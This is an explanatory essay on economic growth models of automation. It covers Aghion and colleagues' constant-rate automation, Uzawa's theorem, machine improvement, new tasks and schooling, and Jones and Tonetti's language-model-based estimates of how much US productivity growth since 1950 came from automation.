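In the table, people end up with almost none of the tasks but 71 percent of the income. Aghion and his co-authors got a similar result in a simulation that starts with no automation and has effective labor growing by 2 percent a year. Capital's share of income rises from zero to about a third and stops there, so labor keeps about two thirds of income while its share of tasks keeps shrinking toward zero.

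The fourth row of the table shows why. Each automated task produces 683 units, about 43 times as much as the 16 units from each human task. When σ is 0.5, a task's income is inversely proportional to its output, because the price falls faster than the quantity rises. Each human task therefore earns about 43 times as much as each automated one. There are 15 automated tasks for every human task, so labor earns 43/15, or about 2.8 times, as much as capital, and receives 74 percent of total income.

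When the human share of tasks halves again, the number of automated tasks per human task about doubles, which by itself would double capital's income relative to labor's. But output per automated task roughly quadruples while output per human task doubles, so earnings per human task also double relative to earnings per automated task. The two effects cancel, as they do for any σ below 1. In the long run, the spread of automation raises the ratio of capital income to labor income by x/σ a year, while falling prices for what machines produce lower it by (1 − σ)/σ times the growth of capital per worker. Capital per worker grows at x/(1 − σ), so this reduction is also x/σ a year. The ratio therefore stays constant, and wages grow as fast as output.

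Aghion and colleagues connect this to Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow productivity growth, such as many services, expand. In the model, the industries automated by 1990 make up a shrinking share of GDP because their prices keep falling. Automated industries as a whole keep their share only because newly automated industries keep joining them.

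Labor's two-thirds share depends on the numbers used in the simulation. Capital's long-run share of income is (K/Y)^(−(1−σ)/σ), where K/Y is the ratio of capital to annual output. If capital equals three years' output, its share is one third when σ is 0.5 but only about 8 percent when σ is 0.3. The model therefore explains how labor's share can stay constant under constant automation, but not why it should be two thirds.

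The path toward the constant share also only partly fits history. Capital's share rises throughout, whereas in the United States it was roughly stable for much of the twentieth century. But Trammell regards the rise as a strength. He cites Thomas Piketty's evidence that, over the long run, capital's share has risen along with the ratio of capital to output. In a standard model without automation, the two rise together only if σ is above 1, which contradicts most other evidence. With automation, they can rise together when σ is below 1. In the table, capital rises from 2.8 to 3.4 times annual output while its share of income rises from 9 to 26 percent.

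Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain stable growth and income shares differently. In their model, people may invent new tasks for themselves as quickly as machines take over old ones. The automated share of tasks can then stay constant, whereas in the model of Aghion and his co-authors it rises toward 100 percent.

### A single burst of automation in research

For research, Aghion and his co-authors use a simpler goods sector, in which output is the number of workers multiplied by the stock of ideas, A. Income per person then grows at the same rate as ideas. Research consists of many essential tasks, and machines do a share β of them. If machines are plentiful, the researchers are the weak link, and the growth rate of ideas is

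g = [S / (1 − β)^(1/(1−σ))] / A^(1 − φ)

This is the idea production function from the first section with effective research input in place of the number of researchers, S.

Suppose that σ is 0.3, the research difficulty is 3 and the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year. Without automation, ideas grow by 4/3, or 1.33, percent a year. Then machines suddenly take over half of the researchers' remaining tasks, and automation stops. Effective research input and the growth rate of ideas both jump to 2.7 times their old levels, so ideas now grow by 3.6 percent a year. But the extra discoveries use up the easier ideas sooner, and effective research input goes back to growing at 4 percent. Idea growth falls to 1.7 percent after 25 years and 1.5 percent after 50, on its way back to 1.33 percent. The stock of ideas ends up about 39 percent higher than it would have been without the automation.

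The burst is therefore a level effect. It would permanently raise the growth rate only if φ were 1, so that ideas never got harder to find, or if σ were 1, as in the first section's model of automated research. Trammell and Korinek rule out a φ of 1 for the past, because the rising number of researchers would then have made growth speed up.

### Continuous automation of research

A constant automation rate amounts to a small burst every year. The effect of each one fades, but new ones keep arriving, and together they keep growth above the rate that the researchers alone could sustain. Effective research input grows at x/(1 − σ) plus the growth rate of researchers. Dividing this by the research difficulty, as in the first section, gives the long-run growth rate of ideas:

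g = [x/(1 − σ) + growth rate of researchers] / (1 − φ)

The share of tasks automated, β, does not appear in this formula, so two economies with the same automation rate and other parameters grow at the same long-run rate, even if machines do 10 percent of research tasks in one and 90 percent in the other. In the earlier model, where σ is 1, the formula was n/(1 − φ − β), so growth had to rise as machines took over more of the work. The proposed answer to the puzzle of steady growth is therefore that a century of automation leaves growth unchanged if machines keep taking over people's remaining tasks at the same rate. Growth speeds up only if that rate rises.

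The formula also suggests that automation could replace population growth as the source of rising research input. In principle, a fixed number of researchers is enough, because they concentrate on a shrinking set of tasks and the number working on each task keeps rising. In slides on the paper, Aghion and colleagues ask whether automation can replace population growth in this way and answer "Maybe!" They add that the model simply assumes automation at "just the right rate", and that automating research might take a growing number of people. Trammell similarly argues that new technology presumably causes the automation of research, so a complete model would explain the automation rate instead of taking it as given.

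### An example with 2 percent growth

The following table applies the formula with σ = 0.3 and φ = −2, which makes the research difficulty 3. The last column counts only the tasks that people did at the start.

| Automation rate (x) | Growth of researchers | Growth of effective research input | Growth of ideas | Tasks left to people after 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 4% | 1.33% | 100% |
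| 1.4% | 4% | 6% | 2% | 35% |
| 1.4% | 0% | 2% | 0.67% | 35% |
| 4.2% | 0% | 6% | 2% | 4% |

In the second row, automation adds 1.4/0.7, or 2, percent a year to effective research input. Growth in the number of researchers adds another 4 percent, and dividing the total of 6 percent by 3 gives idea growth of 2 percent. Automation accounts for a third of that growth and the rising number of researchers for the rest. If the number of researchers stops growing, idea growth eventually drops to 0.67 percent. To keep it at 2 percent, automation would have to be three times as fast, so the tasks left to people would halve every 16 or 17 years instead of every 50.

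In the goods model, with the same σ, an automation rate of 1.4 percent would by itself produce 2 percent growth. In research, the same rate produces only a third as much growth, because effective research input has to grow by 3 percent for ideas to grow by 1 percent.

Researcher growth of 4 percent is close to the 4.3 percent a year that Bloom and colleagues measured for US research effort. The automation rate of 1.4 percent lies between the averages of 0.8 and 2 percent in the previous section's two imagined histories of research since 1950, but nobody has measured the true rate. The σ of 0.3 is an assumption, a little below the 0.4 to 0.5 that Jones and Tonetti cite for capital and labor in the whole economy. With σ at 0.5, growth in the second row would be 2.27 percent. Without researcher growth, an economy would need an automation rate of only 3 percent to grow by 2 percent a year, and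 people would keep about 11 percent of their original tasks after 75 years.

A more serious problem is that the research difficulty estimate of 3 leaves out any contribution from automation, as the first section noted. If automation added 2 percentage points a year to the growth of effective research input, the difficulty would be about 4.4, and growth in the second row would be only about 1.4 percent. The example therefore shows that a constant automation rate is compatible with steady growth of about the right size, but it is not evidence that automation caused that growth.

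### The conditions for constant growth

The results for goods and for research both require σ to be below 1. As σ approaches 1, x/(1 − σ) grows without limit, and the formulas stop applying. Above 1, machines can replace researchers completely, and Aghion and colleagues show that growth can then explode even without further automation. Partly because such explosive growth has not been observed, they treat values below 1 as the natural case, but this does not help to choose between 0.3 and 0.8. The choice matters because, at a constant x of 1.4 percent, effective research input grows by 2 percent a year if σ is 0.3 and by 7 percent if it is 0.8.

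Automation must also continue without ever being complete. If machines took over the last human task, people would no longer be the scarce input, and growth could explode. If some research tasks could not be automated, x would eventually fall to zero. Growth would then slow gradually from 2 percent to 1.33 percent in the table's second row, and to zero in the rows without researcher growth.

Another condition is that there must be enough capital for automation to be worthwhile. Each automated task must have more capital than each human task has labor, or

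K/β > L/(1 − β)

If the economy in the goods table had kept its original 10 units of capital, output would have risen from 3.6 to 8.4 as the human share of tasks fell from 50 to 25 percent. It would have reached 11.0 at 10 percent and then stopped growing. Below about 9 percent, there would be more workers per human task than machines per automated task, so firms would gain nothing by automating further.

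For the same reason, x must not be too high. Faster automation makes effective labor grow faster, and investment has to be large enough for capital to keep up. If an economy invests 21 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, then in the model's units its capital can keep up as long as effective labor grows by less than 16 percent a year. With σ at 0.5, this means x must be below 8 percent. As x approaches this limit, capital's share of income rises toward 100 percent. Above this limit, machines become the scarce input, firms leave some automatable tasks to people, and an extra machine is as useful as an extra worker. Trammell and Korinek point out that the saving rate is currently far higher than the growth rate of effective labor, so the limit would matter only if automation sped up dramatically.

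These calculations treat the investment rate as fixed. Seth Benzell, the other reviewer in The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, considers this the paper's main weakness. In his work with other economists, people save out of their wages when young and spend their savings in retirement. Automation can shift income from young savers to retired spenders, and investment may then fall enough to make later generations poorer. In the goods model, labor's share of income is constant in the long run, so this shift would stop. But it could slow capital growth during the many decades in which labor's share is still falling.

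The capital condition is harder to meet in research. The formula for idea growth holds only if research capital, meaning laboratories' machines, grows at least as fast as effective research input. Aghion and his co-authors assume that research capital grows with output, which they note is enough if, for instance, φ is positive. But the example uses a φ of −2, in line with the evidence. In the table's last row, effective research input grows by 6 percent a year, while output, and therefore research capital, grows by only 2 percent if the population is constant. The row with no researcher growth and an automation rate of 1.4 percent has the same problem, because research capital would have to grow by 2 percent a year and output grows by only 0.67 percent.

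According to Trammell and Korinek, when φ is negative, the growth rate is the lower of the rates that researchers and capital allow. If the population is constant and research capital only keeps pace with output, the rate that capital allows is zero. When research capital grows by 1 percent, ideas and output each grow by a third of a percent. Capital then grows by only a third of a percent, and so on until growth fades away.

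The row with 4 percent researcher growth just meets the condition, and only if the whole population also grows by 4 percent, so that output grows by 6 percent. But in the United States, the number of researchers rose much faster than the population. If the population grew by 1 percent, output would grow by 3 percent, half as fast as research capital needs to grow.

Laboratories could make up the difference for a while by taking a growing share of the economy's investment. In the last row, research capital would have to grow 4 percentage points faster than output, which would raise its ratio to output about twentyfold in 75 years. That may be possible from a small base, but it cannot go on forever. A more lasting solution would be for the machines to improve, as computers have, so that each dollar of capital produced more research every year.

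## Does the result survive when machines also improve?

In the previous section's goods model, machines never get better at the tasks they already do. But in farming, new machines took over human work and also did earlier machines' work better. Aghion and colleagues give the sequence of plow, tractor, combine harvester and GPS tracking. When machines improve this way, a constant automation rate can still produce constant growth, but capital's share of income stays constant only if something offsets the effect of the better machines.

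### More automation or better machines

In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, Zeira (1998) studied inventions that save labor but require more capital. Firms adopt them only in countries where productivity is already high, which widens the gap between those countries and the rest.

The first section described a version of Zeira's model in which σ is 1. Each task then earns a fixed share of income, however cheap its output becomes, so machines can improve without changing capital's share. But if tasks have equal weights, capital's share always equals the share automated, β. Grossman, Helpman and colleagues report in *Balanced Growth Despite Uzawa* (2017) that the income shares of capital and labor in the United States were very stable from 1945 to about 2000. Taken literally, Zeira's model implies that machines did about a third of all tasks in both 1945 and 2000. If they had taken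 over more tasks, growth and capital's share would both have risen.

Zeira's model can therefore accommodate better machines but not more automation. The constant-rate model, with σ below 1, has the opposite problem.

### Uzawa's theorem

The difficulty comes from Hirofumi Uzawa's theorem. In Grossman and colleagues' version, growth with constant income shares is possible only if σ equals 1 or capital does not become more productive. A cheaper machine counts as more productive because the same money buys more of its work.

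Suppose output grows by 2 percent a year on a balanced path. The value of the capital stock must also grow by 2 percent, because people invest a constant share of output. If machines improve by 1 percent a year, effective capital grows by 3 percent. Output growth is an average of the growth of effective capital and effective labor, weighted by their income shares, so effective labor must be growing by less than 2 percent. Effective capital therefore becomes more plentiful relative to effective labor. With σ below 1, its relative price falls faster than its relative quantity rises, and capital's share shrinks. The shares can stay constant only if effective capital and effective labor grow at the same rate, which means machines cannot be improving.

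American machines did improve. Grossman and colleagues report that between 1947 and 2013 the quality-adjusted price of investment goods, relative to consumer goods, fell by 2.0 percent a year, and the relative price of equipment alone fell by 3.8 percent a year. They also cite a survey by Robert Chirinko that puts σ between capital and labor at 0.4 to 0.6, though one later study found a value above 1. If σ is 0.5 and nothing else had changed, a 2 percent annual improvement would have reduced capital's share from a third to about 9 percent over those 66 years. Capital's share instead held steady for most of the period and then rose.

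If machines also improve, the constant-rate model still explains steady growth, but it no longer explains the historically stable split of income between capital and labor. Better machines only make human tasks more of a bottleneck, so growth still approaches x/(1 − σ). But if machines improve by 2 percent a year and σ is 0.5, capital's share eventually halves every 35 years, and nearly all income goes to labor.

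Aghion and colleagues point out one exception. Automation spreads capital over more tasks, which reduces effective capital. If machines improve at exactly the rate that makes up for this, effective capital grows only as fast as capital itself, as the theorem requires. Writing z for the annual rate at which machines improve, the condition is

z = x(1 − β) / [β(1 − σ)]

With an automation rate of 1 percent and σ at 0.5, steady growth requires machines to improve by 6 percent a year when they do a quarter of all tasks, by 2 percent when they do half, and by 0.2 percent when they do nine-tenths. Economists call this a knife-edge result because it fails if the numbers are even slightly off. Aghion and colleagues concede that it looks unlikely in practice, but suggest that a better account of incentives might justify it.

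### Accelerating growth and intermittent automation

Aghion and his co-authors also tried letting automation adjust to improving technology. In their second simulation, general technology makes the whole economy 2 percent more productive each year, and automation proceeds at whatever rate keeps capital's share constant. That rate is

x = β(1 − σ) × (growth rate of capital per worker)

The shares stay constant for 150 years, but growth accelerates because the automation rate rises. If capital grows as fast as output, growth is roughly 2 percent divided by 1 − β. With σ at 0.5, the economy grows by 2.5 percent a year when machines do a fifth of all tasks, which requires an automation rate of 0.25 percent. When machines do three-fifths of tasks, growth reaches 5 percent and the required automation rate is 1.5 percent. Automation stops after year 150, and growth then falls back toward 2 percent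 while capital's share declines.

This simulation therefore matches the stable income shares of the twentieth century but not its stable growth. It too works only if firms automate at exactly the required rate, and nothing in the model makes them do so.

The third simulation alternates between thirty years of automation at a constant rate and thirty years without any. Technology improves by 0.4 percent a year throughout. Automation raises growth and tends to raise capital's share of income. During the pauses, growth is lower and the improving technology reduces capital's share. Ten years into the second pause, capital's share is still relatively high and growth is relatively low, which Aghion and colleagues think at least superficially resembles the United States in recent years. They add that other parameter values give very different outcomes.

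This explanation implies much larger swings in growth than the United States has had between long periods. If capital earns a third of income and is growing by 2 percent a year when automation stops, output growth drops immediately to about 1.1 percent and then gradually falls toward 0.4 percent. Pauses in particular industries might cancel out across the economy, but then the economy as a whole would be automating continuously, and the original problem would return.

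### Automation that offsets better machines

In *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024) model all technical progress as new capital. Machines can replace people at a task or get better at a task they already do. When σ is below 1, automation raises capital's share of income and better machines lower it, which an earlier draft (Jones and Liu, 2022) describes as a "tug of war." Because automation can offset the effect of better machines, the economy can follow a balanced path that satisfies Uzawa's theorem.

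This contest need not be a knife-edge, as a simple version shows. The condition in the previous formula assumes that a machine new to a task is immediately as productive as machines in tasks automated long ago. Suppose instead that firms replace workers as soon as a machine costs no more than the workers do, and that the machine then improves by z a year. A welding robot, for example, might at first be barely cheaper than a welder and become much cheaper later.

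Each year, a fraction x of human tasks passes to machines. Because the new machines cost about as much as the workers they replace, spending on those tasks stays the same, but the income now goes to capital. Capital's share therefore gains x times labor's share. Meanwhile, the cost of the tasks already automated falls by z a year. With σ below 1, their share of total spending shrinks by (1 − σ)z, and capital's share falls by (1 − σ)z times its current level. The gain and the loss are equal when

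capital's share / labor's share = x / [(1 − σ)z]

Wages and output per worker then grow at x/(1 − σ), the same rate as in the simple model. The table gives the long-run results for σ = 0.5.

| Automation rate (x) | Improvement of machines (z) | Long-run growth | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 2% | 33% |
| 1% | 8% | 2% | 20% |
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 1% | 20% |
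| 2% | 4% | 4% | 50% |

In the first three rows, machines improve at very different rates, but long-run growth is always 2 percent. Faster improvement raises growth only temporarily, because the automated tasks become so cheap that further savings on them add little to growth. If a machine improves by 22 percent a year, as computers did in their slowest decade, the share of spending that goes to its task halves about every seven years. Jones and Liu say the limited effect of computing on the whole economy is one of the facts their model can explain.

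The balance is also stable. If capital's share is above its long-run level, the annual loss from cheaper machines exceeds the gain from automation, and the share falls back. The two rates therefore don't have to match in any special way, and machines don't have to do nearly all tasks before growth becomes steady. Incentives explain part of this, since a firm loses money if it keeps paying workers after a machine has become cheaper. As wages rise, machines that were once too expensive become worth buying, which is Zeira's reasoning about rich and poor countries applied to one country over time. But it is still an assumption that x and z are steady.

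The American figures give plausible magnitudes. If capital's share is a third, σ is 0.5 and machines improve by 3.8 percent a year, the rate for equipment, the formula implies an automation rate of 0.95 percent and growth of 1.9 percent. If machines improve by only 2.0 percent a year, the rate for investment goods as a whole, the implied automation rate is 0.5 percent and growth is 1 percent, so half of actual growth would have to come from something else, such as education. Neither calculation tests the model, because both derive the automation rate from capital's share instead of measuring it.

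The model may also help explain the period since 2000, when capital's share rose and productivity growth was mostly weak. If the economy starts in the table's first row and machine improvement slows from 4 to 2 percent a year, wage growth drops to about 1 percent at first, and capital's share begins a slow climb from 33 toward 50 percent. Growth recovers over several decades if the automation rate stays the same. Jones and Liu mention that their framework can produce both the productivity slowdown and labor's falling share. A burst of automation would also raise capital's share, but it would not explain slow growth.

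### New tasks for people

Machines may take over old tasks while people acquire new ones. In *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016), researchers can look for ways to automate existing tasks or invent new tasks for workers. The model arranges tasks in order from N − 1 to N, and machines can do every task up to a point I. Automation raises I, while a new task raises N and makes the oldest task obsolete. The share of tasks that machines can do is I − (N − 1), which stays constant if I and N rise at the same speed.

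*On the Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Growth and Employment*, a survey published by BBVA's OpenMind, explains this balance through firms' incentives. If automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, labor becomes cheaper. Firms then gain less from replacing workers and more from inventing tasks that use them, so research shifts toward new tasks until labor's share of income recovers.

Acemoglu and Restrepo find that if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, the economy ends up automating every task. In *The Race between man and machine* (2018), a short summary of their work, they write that new tasks need not arrive as fast as existing ones are automated, and that the profit motive pushes strongly toward balance but does not guarantee it.

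New tasks alone also don't offset the effect of better machines. If the share of tasks automated is constant and σ is below 1, improving machines still reduce capital's share, as Uzawa's theorem implies. To keep income shares constant, automation would have to proceed somewhat faster than new tasks appear. Better machines encourage this by making workers comparatively expensive. But if machines keep getting cheaper relative to workers, it could eventually become profitable to automate everything. Whether that happens depends on how much more productive people are in the new tasks than in the old ones.

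### More schooling

Grossman and colleagues' solution relies on education rather than automation. They ask whether the improvement of machines could have been offset by the rise in years of schooling among Americans born between 1876 and 1982. The usual model of education does not work here because it treats an educated worker as equivalent to several uneducated ones. More schooling then has the same effect as more labor, so Uzawa's theorem still rules out steady growth with improving machines.

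Their alternative is that machines raise the value of schooling more than they raise the value of raw labor. Balanced growth then requires

(1 − σ)z = σ × (F_L/F_K) × ∂(F_s/F_L)/∂K × (ds/dt)

Here s is the level of schooling, and F_L, F_K and F_s are the extra output from one more unit of labor, capital and schooling. The left side measures how strongly better machines lower capital's share, and the right side measures how strongly rising schooling raises it. The derivative on the right measures how more capital affects the value of schooling relative to raw labor. In the usual model of education this derivative is zero, so the equation holds only if z is zero too.

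Incentives also help keep growth steady when machines improve. In one version of the model, people choose how much of their lives to spend in school. In another, they choose whether to train as managers. More capital makes education more worthwhile, so people get more of it, and the economy converges to balanced growth. But the extra education must exactly offset the improvement in machines, and Grossman and colleagues show that this happens essentially only for one class of production functions. They call these requirements strong but argue that the evidence does not obviously contradict them.

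This account fits recent decades less well. Schooling has levelled off among younger Americans while equipment has continued to get cheaper, so capital's share should have started to fall. Instead, it has risen since about 2000. Schooling may have helped to stabilize income shares in the twentieth century, but it cannot explain the rise since then without some other force, such as automation.

### Better machines in research

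Improving machines are less of a problem for models of research than for models of goods production. The Kaldor facts describe income shares in the whole economy, and there is no comparable evidence that laboratories have split their budgets between machines and people in constant proportions. A model of research therefore has to explain steady idea growth but not constant shares. When σ is below 1 and machines are plentiful, researchers are the bottleneck, so better machines do not change the previous section's formula for long-run idea growth.

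Better machines also remove a difficulty from the previous section, where research capital grew too slowly to keep up with effective research input. In the example there, with σ at 0.3, an automation rate of 1.4 percent adds 2 percentage points to researcher growth of 4 percent. Effective research input therefore grows by 6 percent a year, but output grows by only 3 percent if the population grows by 1 percent. Laboratories that spend a constant share of output on machines can close the gap if those machines improve by about 3 percent a year. Prices of American equipment as a whole fell faster than that, and computer prices fell far faster, though the prices of laboratory buildings presumably did not.

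Automation and better machines work against each other in research much as they do in goods production. If a laboratory replaces researchers whenever a machine becomes cheaper, the contribution to effective research input is again x/(1 − σ), and the machines' share of the laboratory's budget can settle at a constant level. Here too, the automation rate determines long-run growth, and faster computers alone bring only a temporary gain.

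By contrast, if new human tasks in research, such as programming or bioinformatics, keep the automated share constant, researchers never become concentrated on fewer tasks. The term x/(1 − σ) then disappears from the formula, and idea growth depends only on the number of researchers, unless people are more productive in the new tasks than in the old ones. Growth would be steady because the new tasks had cancelled the effect of automation.

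All of this depends on σ being below 1. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate for computer vision is 1 or slightly higher, so the conclusion may not hold for research done mostly on computers.

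## Does measured automation account for past growth?

The calculations so far have either assumed an automation rate or derived it from capital's share of income. Jones and Tonetti estimated the rate directly, from lists of tasks and the dates when machines took them over. Their central estimate is that nearly all American productivity growth since 1950 depended on automation, but if the true automation rate is half what they estimated, their method cannot show that automation mattered.

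The figures below come from the version of 29 March 2026, which Jones and Tonetti marked as preliminary. A newer version, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), appeared in November as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Between the two versions, on 30 June 2026, Jones went on leave from Stanford and began paid employment at the AI company Anthropic, according to a disclosure in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), the Chinese translation of a journal article.

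### Dating the automation of tasks

Most of the data are official statistics on output, capital, labor and incomes. They cover US private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries from 1987 to 2017. But no agency records which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to research the history of each industry, but instead used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes up what it finds.

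The language model first listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector. Each had to be a task that people could do and that the industry did in 1950 and still does today. For car making, these included assembling engines, fitting windshields and managing the factory. The model then estimated, at ten-year intervals, the percentage of each task that machines did. The share automated, β, is the unweighted average of these percentages over all tasks.

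The second column of the table shows the resulting shares for private business, and the other columns are calculated from those shares. The automation rate is the fall in the natural logarithm of the human share, divided by the number of years.

| Year | Share automated (β) | Tasks left to people | Share of all tasks automated per year since previous date | Automation rate (x) since previous date |
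|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 67% | – | – |
| 1975 | 55% | 45% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 2000 | 72% | 28% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| 2023 | 81% | 19% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The flow of newly automated tasks fell by more than half, but so did the number of tasks left to automate, and the rate stayed close to its average of 1.7 percent, as the constant-rate explanation requires. Average rates in individual industries, however, ranged from 1.6 percent in retail trade to 4.2 percent in computers and electronics, and the rate in software rose substantially over time.

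The evidence that the automation rate was steady is weaker than the table suggests, because small errors in β matter more as the human share shrinks. If machines did 76 percent of tasks in 2023 instead of 81 percent, the automation rate since 2000 was 0.7 percent. If they did 86 percent, it was 3.0 percent. With 100 to 150 tasks of equal weight, reclassifying five to eight of them could produce either result. The data therefore cannot rule out that automation slowed sharply after 2000, or that it sped up.

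In the January version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to calculate margins of error. Repetition would show how consistent the language model is, but it would not reveal a date that the model gets wrong in the same way every time. The published instructions also need some correction, since those for car making refer to the fraction of farms that had automated each task.

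Another problem is that the list of tasks is fixed. Jones and Tonetti treat new kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks, so a GPS-guided tractor is another way to till the soil. Entering data into a spreadsheet or repairing a computer therefore never counts as a new human task. If people have acquired many such tasks, the share of all work done by machines has risen more slowly than the table indicates.

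### From the automation rate to productivity growth

The next step is to work out how much of growth came from workers getting better at their tasks and how much from their having fewer tasks to do. Jones and Tonetti calculate the growth of effective labor per worker from output per unit of labor, adjusting for changes in labor's share of income. It comes to 2.3 percent a year since 1950. This excludes the effect of rising education, which is already removed from the official statistics.

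As in the constant-rate model, automation adds x/(1 − σ) to this growth by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, the remainder is

baseline growth = 2.3% − 1.7%/0.7 = −0.1%

Baseline growth includes people's improvement at individual tasks and anything that makes all tasks more productive, such as better products or a better allocation of workers among firms. It is roughly zero. To explain this initially surprising result, Jones and Tonetti suggest comparing a college graduate of today, without a computer, with one from 1950. Today's graduate would probably not be much faster at inverting a matrix or writing an essay.

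Machines must therefore account for the growth. TFP growth can be written as

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead

Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 35 percent, so machines improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

The choice of 0.3 for σ rests on studies of substitution between capital and labor as a whole. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of many estimates, which average 0.3, and recent studies that find values between 0.4 and 0.7. They regard these figures as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms also automate more tasks, which makes capital and labor look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

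### Are costly tasks automated first?

The calculation needs the share of labor costs in the tasks that machines take over each year, and counting tasks only approximates that share. Suppose machines take over two of the 100 tasks that people do. If 4 percent of all workers do those two tasks, automation frees twice as much labor as the count suggests, and if only 1 percent do them, it frees half as much.

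Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use, on average, at least as much labor as the tasks people still do. This assumption makes their estimate of baseline growth an upper bound and their estimate of the machines' lead a lower bound.

They defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard. Human walking and vision improved over millions of years of evolution, but people did not evolve to play chess or do long division. When σ is below 1, an economy needs every task done, so the tasks people do slowly absorb the most labor. If those tasks are also the easiest for machines, they are automated first.

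The argument is plausible for arithmetic, but less so as a general rule. Some tasks take a lot of labor because the economy needs a great deal of them, not because people are bad at them. Jones and Tonetti concede that such differences in importance narrow the gap between the two sides of their inequality. They also note that future research could test the assumption. If newly automated tasks used half as much labor as the average human task, the effect on the results would be the same as halving the automation rate.

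### Why switching adds nothing and freezing removes 87 percent

According to Jones and Tonetti, automating a task does not itself raise TFP. If a firm replaces a welder as soon as a robot is equally cheap, a weld costs the same on the day of the switch, and the gain comes afterwards. If the switch happens in 1970 and the robot then improves by 3.6 percent a year more than the welder would have, by 2023 the weld costs about a seventh of what it would have cost by hand.

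The two effects of automation in the constant-rate model give the same result. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks raises effective labor by 2.4 percent a year, which adds 1.6 points of growth at labor's share of 65 percent. Spreading machines over more tasks lowers effective capital by 4.5 percent a year, which subtracts the same 1.6 points. The machines' own improvement of about 3.5 percent a year offsets most of that decline, so effective capital per unit of capital should have fallen by 1.0 percent a year, as it did in the data. Without automation, it would be hard to explain why American capital appeared to get less productive during decades when machinery improved.

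In the simplest goods model, machines are much cheaper than people at every task they can do, so each switch from people to machines brings an immediate gain. Such gains also occur in practice if regulation or habit delays a switch that would already save money. Jones and Tonetti rule out these immediate gains by assuming that firms switch as soon as costs are equal.

One counterfactual measures automation's contribution over a longer period by assuming that machines take over no new tasks after 1950. Machines and people keep improving at their historical rates, but machines can do only the third of tasks they did in 1950. At first, TFP still grows by 1.2 percent a year. But as the automated tasks get cheaper, they make up a shrinking share of total spending. By 2023, capital's share of income is practically zero instead of 42 percent, and TFP growth has fallen to its baseline of −0.1 percent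 a year.

Over the whole period, the freeze lowers average TFP growth by 1.0 percentage point a year, or 87 percent of the total. TFP was about 2.4 times as high in 2023 as in 1950, but with the freeze it would have been only about 1.1 times as high.

The answers of zero and 87 percent therefore differ only in whether improvements made after the switch count as part of automation's contribution. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms, when a firm like Google contributed little in its first year but has contributed a great deal since.

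The freeze is an accounting exercise, not a forecast of what a ban on automation would have done. With no new tasks to automate, engineers would presumably have looked for other ways to raise productivity, such as better tools for workers. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would shift this way, so the true loss would probably have been smaller.

Freezing automation in single industries also removes less growth.

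| Sector and year of freeze | Automation rate | TFP growth | Machines' lead, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers, 1987 | 4.2% | 12.8% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade, 1987 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 8.5 points | 50% |
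| Software, 1987 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 3.8 points | 50% |

One reason is that a freeze in 1987 leaves less time for the loss to build up. The computer industry automated fastest but lost the smallest share of its growth. Its baseline growth was as high as 9 percent a year, presumably because its products improved so quickly. A chip factory gets more productive when it makes denser chips, whether people or machines do the work.

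### How much depends on the automation rate

Jones and Tonetti repeated the calculation with other values. The results for private business are as follows.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| TFP growth lost in the freeze, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not given |

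A higher σ makes automation more important here, even though it makes weak links less severe. The measured automation rate stays the same while x/(1 − σ) rises with σ, so automation explains more of the growth in effective labor. At a σ of 0.5 it explains too much, because baseline growth would have to be −0.9 percent a year. This negative baseline is why the lost growth exceeds 100 percent. It would mean that, apart from automation and better machines, the economy became about half as productive between 1950 and 2023, which is hard to believe. A σ of 0.5 and an automation rate of 1.7 percent are therefore unlikely to both be right.

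Even the central estimate is somewhat hard to reconcile with Jones's earlier growth accounting. For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, so everything else in baseline growth must have lowered productivity by 0.6 percent a year. Yet the earlier accounting attributed 0.3 points of annual growth in income per person to better use of talent and capital. If people improved by 0.5 percent a year and better allocation added 0.3 points, the formula with σ at 0.3 implies an automation rate of about 1.05 percent. If the bounds are exact, the boost from machines would then explain about a third of TFP growth.

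If the automation rate were halved, baseline growth could explain almost all TFP growth, and the machines' lead could be as small as 0.1 points. Automation might still have mattered a great deal, because 0.1 is a lower bound, but the calculation would no longer show that it did. Halving the rate is not an extreme assumption, since machines starting from 33 percent of tasks in 1950 would still be doing 64 percent in 2023, instead of 81 percent. No one has checked the language model's answers closely enough to rule out an error of that size.

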